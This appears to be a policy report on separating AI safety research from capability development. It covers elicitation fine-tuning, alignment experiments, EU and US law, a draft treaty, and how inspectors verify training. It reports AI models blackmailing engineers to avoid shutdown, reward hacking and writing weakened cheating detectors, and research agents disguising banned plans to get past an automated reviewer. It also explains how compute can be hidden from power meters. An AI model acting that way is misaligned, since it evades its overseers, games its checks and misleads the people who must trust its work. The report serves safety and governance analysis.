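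The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and beat DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, by roughly 3 to 5 points.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. If they are right, ordinary training that makes a model a better agent could raise the risk more than training on hacking puzzles did. They also point out that dangerous abilities can be a byproduct of training for general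 science or security skills.

OpenAI wanted to measure risk, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But the biology run also produced a more capable model. The run used the same reinforcement learning system as OpenAI's commercial reasoning models and some of the data used for Deep Research, its web research product. It would count as development under the logic of the 1976 clause on development testing, which applies whether the explosive is for war or for digging canals. OpenAI limited the harm by withholding the retrained weights and publishing only a general description of the method, but it had still developed the more capable model.

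### Testing a fixed model

The same study tested ways to raise the model's scores without retraining it. Having the model choose among several possible next steps in hacking puzzles raised its score by at most four percentage points, and letting several copies vote on biology questions did not help. But the team estimated that with 367 attempts per puzzle, the model would solve 75 percent of the professional ones. Tests like these don't change the model, but anyone who has the same model can copy the approach that works best.

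Test questions can also become training material. OpenAI's biology run used parts of WMDP, a public question set that researchers wrote to measure hazardous knowledge in models. So an evaluation that changes no weights may still help develop capabilities later, if someone trains on its questions.

### Making models misbehave on purpose

A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers do not want, for example by deceiving its users. Some researchers deliberately produce such models because, as *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* explains, they need a measurable behaviour to study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that researchers can practise detecting. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested the screening of training data by having a Claude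 model write data that made a small research model misaligned. They never deployed the misaligned model.

Most of this training changes how a model tends to behave but adds little to its capabilities. The models can be harmful if they leak, but a rule on capability development would have little reason to cover them.

The exception may be experiments that copy a company's real training. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of research papers, describes an Anthropic study of reward hacking, or cheating on the scoring of a task. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. When asked to write programs that detect reward hacking, it wrote ones only 65 percent as effective as normal.

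Such a run could also make a model better at programming, although a model that fakes its test results is under less pressure to learn to pass the tests. The run's tasks and methods were close to those of ordinary training for a coding model, and the main difference was that the researchers wanted it to go wrong.

### Alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. It is often part of making the product, so the developer keeps the resulting model and sells access to it.

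*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional dilemmas. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

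The researchers first used about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, but this reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these, with about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 percent. A set of only 3 million tokens did equally well, although in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

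In another experiment, training on documents about that statement, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

These are improvements in behaviour, and nothing in them suggests the model got better at chemistry or programming. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model learns new facts better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chats. A developer could use that finding to teach a model almost any subject. The work also has commercial value, since customers are presumably more willing to let a well-behaved model act on its own. Anthropic credits these methods, along with other changes, for better behaviour in its models since Claude Opus 4.5.

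### AI agents doing safety research

AI agents can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into unsafe answers).

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

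share closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried 1,601 methods. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and also did so on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability, measured by tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. With the winning methods, the knowledge score stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and the mathematics score did so in seven. The instruction-following score fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. These methods still passed because each test had only a few hundred questions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

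A regulator worried about capability development would need to check for gains instead of losses. The same tests would probably miss gains of a similar size, and they do not cover skills such as programming or biology. Still, the scores show no sign that these runs made the small models more capable.

The knowledge from these experiments is harder to contain. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

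Anthropic has published the agents' software for others to use. Little of the procedure is specific to safety, since the agents look for training methods that raise a score. A developer who replaced the safety tests with programming tests could probably use much the same software to develop capabilities.

The agents also showed that a sincere company's declaration can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Mostly, agents reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent disguised a banned plan to try to get it past an automated reviewer. None of these eight produced a leading method, but they suggest that when agents plan the runs, a regulator would also have to ask whether the company knows what its agents are doing.

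An earlier project comes even closer to capability work. In 2026, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better ways of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This is a safety question because people may one day have to supervise models more able than themselves. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

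A score of zero means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and a score of one means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the agents reached 0.97. But a method that gets nearly full performance from a strong model despite weak supervision is also a way to build more capable models, whatever the purpose of the research.

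### Small experiments and the share of compute they use

Before a large training run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and data and to estimate how the results will change with size. These models are useful mainly as a guide to the larger run. The same calculations could help a developer predict when a larger model will become dangerous and decide how to build that model, whether the developer calls the work safety research or product development.

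Experiments of this kind appear to use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published their analysis as *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
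|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. The estimates don't divide it further, so roughly 90 percent is an upper limit for OpenAI's experiments, and they don't show how much was safety work.

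The OpenAI estimate is based on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they went public, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run costs, and that model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

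The shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of operations is probably smaller. OpenAI has also grown a great deal since 2024, so the split may have changed. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Even with these uncertainties, a research exemption that covered every experiment could exempt most of a developer's R&D spending. It would also exempt work that other companies could use. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns which ideas work could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. A company that follows others needs fewer experiments, so MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with this argument, but Z.ai's share is not.

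### Do safety scores separate the two kinds of work?

Some researchers think that measuring results can distinguish safety work from capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability. The title refers to presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

To see which safety tests allowed this, they combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, chosen to best capture the differences between the models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

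| Safety test (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
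| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests were about as closely correlated with capability as ordinary ability tests. Ren and colleagues found this close correlation with capability in around half of the safety tests they examined. A developer could therefore train a generally more capable model, declare the run as safety work, and cite a real rise in one of these scores.

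But the other half of the results support the view that safety can be separated from capability. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and they were more sycophantic, so progress on those problems had to come from something other than general capability.

Later studies mostly support this mixed picture. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents. The models' general knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded group of 40 models, so it is not clear that more capable models behave worse. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other tests that they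 do.

The clearest evidence that safety can be separated from capabilities comes from models of similar ability. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both score about 33 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3 Haiku a safety score of 0.81 and Mixtral 8x22B a score of 0.24. Their developers must have done something that affected safety without visibly changing the GPQA score.

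The safety scores are less reliable than these comparisons suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. A developer who had to show a safety gain could therefore choose a favourable test. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. On another test, which Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled every example "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models.

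### The case that the two cannot be separated

Others argue that much safety work is inherently capability work. Ren and colleagues set out a version of this argument for alignment, in which people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences makes it smarter. The usual reply is that alignment concerns how easily people can direct a model, which is different from what the model can do. Ren and colleagues distrust both arguments and instead measure how scores on safety tests correlate with general capabilities. Their results support the view that safety work is capability work for tests of human preference, but not for tests of jailbreaks or sycophancy.

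A stronger sceptical argument is that comparing a model before and after a run can show whether that model became more capable, but not what the developers learned or how they will use it. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so their correlations do not address this argument.

The measuring approach seems to work fairly well when the main result of a run is a model. Under it, most of Anthropic's alignment training would probably pass as safety work, and OpenAI's biology run would count as capability development even though its purpose was sincere. The approach would work much less well for small experiments and automated research, where a run can produce a weak model but its developers can still learn from it how to build a stronger one.

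## How do current AI rules and proposals treat research?

The main European and American laws on advanced AI require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents, but they don't limit how much training a developer may do. Many of these duties begin only when a model is released, so describing a training run as research changes fairly little before then.

The label would matter much more under a rule that limited training, such as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would let an international body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, but a developer's own declaration would have no effect. Anthropic's voluntary rule relies much more on declared purpose. For 14 days, the company won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research,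 but it may use it for safety research.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exclusions for research. The first, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exclusion narrow, so a model that a company trains partly to sell would fail the test. In the whaling case, by contrast, the International Court of Justice accepted that a research programme could serve other goals too.

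Article 2(8) is much broader. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, so ordinary product development qualifies as well as scientific research. The exclusion depends on when the work is done, much as the 1976 rule on development testing depended on where the test took place. It doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out a recruitment system on actual job applicants.

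The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But one duty can begin before release. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their compute in advance.

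This duty does not seem to apply to a developer that never intends to release its model, because the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market or into service. The preamble also exempts a model that a company develops and uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a laboratory that keeps its strongest model private and uses it to build the next one for sale.

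Purpose also affects how the compute is counted. According to the preamble, the total includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer just above the threshold could argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count. Excluding that training would rarely bring a model below the threshold, since it usually uses a small share of the compute.

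The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rely mostly on training compute. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third rule applies whether the modification is meant to make the model safer or more capable.

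### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers as soon as they start training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It has no general exception for research. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Some duties, including publishing a transparency report, begin only when the company deploys the model. Under the law, giving a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" doesn't count as deployment, so outside testers can examine an unreleased model before the company publishes the report. "Primary" is looser than the European "sole", so a test that also has some commercial use would still qualify.

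Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Research is one kind of internal use, so calling the work research doesn't remove this duty. But the company does the assessments itself, and the state sees only the summary.

The law's clearest exception for safety work concerns incident reporting. A company must report when its model deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Identical behaviour during such an evaluation need not be reported. The exception is reasonable because researchers provoke deception to study it, and a duty to report every success would discourage them. But a company with an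 embarrassing incident might be tempted to describe it afterward as a test. The best evidence against that claim would be the absence of a test plan dated before the incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research. Applying the exemption would have meant checking whether an institution was accredited, which is easy, and whether its work was academic research, which is harder. A company could not have gained the exemption by calling its work academic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to follow California's law more closely.

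### Limits on training in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would administer the rules. The draft has these limits on training:

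| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring; only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By then, developers had already trained several models with more compute than the upper limit, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's commentary cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for numerical limits, but it does not cite the treaty's exemption for peaceful explosions.

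The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights), and the definition does not mention purpose. It therefore covers elicitation training but not tests of a fixed model. Under Article II, work that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to study deception would be treated the same as one trying to build the most powerful model it could. This is the opposite of the approach Judge Abraham favoured in the whaling case, where he wanted the Court to presume good faith, although the draft also provides a way to settle disputes.

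Under Article IV, the technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. A safety purpose can therefore change what is allowed, but only after someone other than the developer has accepted it.

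Article II defines twenty terms, but not "safety evaluation". Without a carve-out, a developer who wanted to repeat OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, in which OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, could use at most 10²³ FLOP, or about 2 percent of the model's original training compute. If the developer needed more, the technical body would have to decide, without guidance from the draft, whether making a model more dangerous can count as a safety evaluation.

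Much alignment research would need no exception. One of the larger training sets in Anthropic's experiments on blackmail had about 85 million tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token, training even a trillion-weight model on that set once would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around a twentieth of the level at which monitoring begins.

Larger alignment experiments might face an unintended obstacle. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include a new way to make models safer. The technical body could add it, but researchers would first have to persuade the body to approve a technique they had tried only at small scale.

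### Limits on research in the draft treaty

Article VIII restricts research separately, whatever amount of compute it uses. It covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the agreement, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Restricted work includes:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models, or dramatically reduce the compute they need;
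- ways to train models across many small sites, outside monitored facilities;
- better AI chips, and better ways to make them.

The article has no exception for safety research, but most safety research wouldn't need one because the test concerns what the work would do. This is close to the 1976 clause on development testing. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities.

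The test is easy to apply to some of companies' published safety work. For example, training a small model to misbehave so that others can practise detecting the misbehaviour would probably be unrestricted. Better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision are harder to classify, because they could also make general-purpose models significantly more capable. Researchers may not know in advance whether a method will do that, and words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" leave much to judgment.

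A research controls division within the technical body would make that judgment. It would classify restricted work as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Its director-general could change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. A country could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or host it for a foreign company.

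The coalition could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a number that seems manageable to monitor. They acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

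### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November 2026, he announced two steps in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The first was to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to alignment and related projects. Smaller-scale research continued.

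Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. One reader commented that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to their later training. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably provoke a whistleblower. There is no evidence that the delay is a sham, but a halt to one kind of training reveals little about the rest.

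The second step applies to finished models. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work specifically on safety and alignment may go ahead if the company considers the model safe for internal use, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). So two researchers could want to give the same new model very similar tasks on the same day, and only the one working on capabilities would have to wait.

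Radar Digital doesn't define capabilities research or mention an outside body that decides which projects qualify. Since the rule is voluntary, Anthropic presumably decides. METR, an AI safety nonprofit, may provide some outside scrutiny, because Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which suggests one reason the company would want a wait.

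Amodei also wants a legal version of the wait, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This wording refers to the effect of the research, so it could be stricter than the voluntary rule. If a new model found a better training method during a safety project, and the company used that method to build a stronger successor, the project would arguably have broken the legal version but not the voluntary one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait under the proposal, but the quoted passage doesn't specify who would decide whether a particular use enhances capabilities.

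Other parts of the proposal would apply to research more directly than current laws do. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. A federal law along these lines would therefore leave room for California's.

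Research spending could bring a company under the rules proposed in Anthropic's legislative framework of June 2026. The framework would cover developers that passed 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objected that the compute threshold could affect smaller developers. The revenue and spending conditions largely address that objection, and the spending condition would also prevent a company from escaping the rules by staying in the research stage and selling nothing.

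### How much the delays would slow progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both steps. Lifland reports a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is plausible because research would continue during the delay, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development spending at three AI companies.

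The waiting period does better in the model, provided that companies apply it throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume that it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimates are most useful for comparing the two measures, and they suggest that restricting what a company does with a new model matters more than postponing a single run.

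Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead without slowing the technology much.

### Proposals from governments

None of the recent government AI initiatives appears to include a verified limit on training. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that Britain would promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiators would need to decide, as California did, whether incidents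 during research count, but there would be no training limit to exempt research from.

The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord has encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. Amodei welcomes both measures. They could help governments learn what happens inside laboratories, which governments would need to know under a limit, but neither restricts what the laboratories do.

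### Should safety research be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that a slowdown is meant to give safety research time to catch up. If Anthropic kept a new model from all its researchers for 14 days, it would delay the people looking for flaws in the model as much as those building its successor. A strict limit on training could also stop evaluators from learning what a determined attacker could do with a model that is already public.

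More general arguments also favor leaving research alone. The EU Act's preamble cites respect for freedom of science as a reason for excluding research, and a university that trains a modest model poses little danger. Even Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". One precedent they cite for restricting research is the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to use that law to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the law was constitutional.

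They would restrict research anyway because better methods can undo a limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

after four years, and would drop below the monitoring threshold a few months later. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An exemption for research on training methods would therefore weaken the limit even if every researcher were honest.

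This argument is convincing for work that makes training more efficient, but much less so for testing fixed models or studying small misaligned ones. Its strength also depends on how strict the main rule is. Under the European and Californian laws, a false research label would mostly delay or avoid some paperwork. Under Anthropic's rule, it would give a project a head start of at most two weeks, compared with about three months under a 90-day wait. Under the draft treaty, it could allow an otherwise prohibited run, which is a good reason to require permission.

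Requiring permission could block useful safety research. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country could veto an exemption for a larger run. An American laboratory with a promising safety experiment would need China's consent, and China might refuse because it didn't want the laboratory to learn anything useful.

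## What can an inspector learn about a training run, and does it reveal purpose?

With enough access, an inspector could learn how large a training run was, what data it used and what the resulting model can do. Many of the tools for this don't exist yet, but experiments in 2026 suggest that parts of it are feasible. The developer's reason for the run is much harder to establish. Physical measurements look the same whatever the reason, so the evidence has to come from the training data, the goals the training rewards, what happens to the model afterward, and the people involved.

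Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, divide an inspector's task into four parts:

- confirming that declared runs took place as declared;
- confirming that those runs comply with the rules;
- confirming that known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- confirming that there are no large hidden data centres.

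Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and only rules that refer to measurable properties of models, data or code. "Safety research" is not such a property. Someone would first have to translate it into things an inspector can measure, and they leave that to others.

### Counting the chips

Governments could track new AI chips fairly easily, because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

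Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used mostly public sources, so a government could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

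That gap matters under a strict limit. About 1,600 H100 chips could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, and a building that holds them is well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Even a complete count of chips would show only how much training a country could do.

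### Estimating training compute

An inspector who knows the size of the model and the amount of data can calculate the training compute using the usual formula of six operations per weight per token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying by each weight and adding the result, which takes two operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much computation (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) and so adds the other four operations.

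For a model with 30 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Under the draft treaty, this run would need approval and monitoring whether the developer was a company building a commercial assistant, a laboratory studying how models learn to deceive, or an evaluator trying to find out how dangerous a model could become. Replacing every document about gardening with one about viruses would not change this, because a token takes the same amount of computation to process whatever it means.

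The inspector can compare this figure with the time the chips were busy. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, which is a plausible rate, 1,000 chips need

5.4 × 10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.35 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 16 days. If the chips were busy for 30 days, the inspector has a reason to ask about the other 14, although the explanation may be a failed run or inefficient code.

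The formula is approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so only that fraction counts. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates attempts at each task, which takes compute that the formula leaves out.

The amount of compute used can sometimes cast doubt on a declared purpose. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail needed very little training, so a developer who declared a similar study and used 10²³ FLOP would need to explain why it used so much. But a developer can choose a study that justifies a large run, as with Japan's whale catch.

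### Measuring energy

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter outside the developer's control might seem to offer an independent count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation a developer could hide from such a meter. The main difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with things the meter can't detect, such as the precision of the numbers. In simplified form, their energy limit is

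hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose a developer declares 100 operations that could each have used between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. Up to 50 units of the metered energy could then have gone to hidden work, enough for 50 operations at one unit each. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

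Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter alone might not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This upper bound is cautious because it combines the conditions most favourable to a cheat, even if no real schedule could achieve them all at once. But they also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

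When the inspector had much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under matching conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. If that result holds for a whole data centre, the operator of one capable of 10²⁵ FLOP in the monitoring period could still hide 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the entire 30-billion-weight run used.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Chips running a finished model do only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass and an update to the weights, and repeating this cycle leaves a pattern in the power draw. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested looking for such patterns but warned that many of the methods seemed easy to fool.

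Four experiments in 2026 tested the idea. Rahman and Tajdari used readings built into the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped an external probe around one chip's power cables. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but compared its readings with recordings of approved work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

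| Study | Main result | Result when the developer disguises training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent of work classified correctly | 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent classified correctly | At least 99 percent detected for three disguises; 48 to 88 percent for a fourth, or at least 98 percent with an extra test |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of training detected | At least 99.9 percent |
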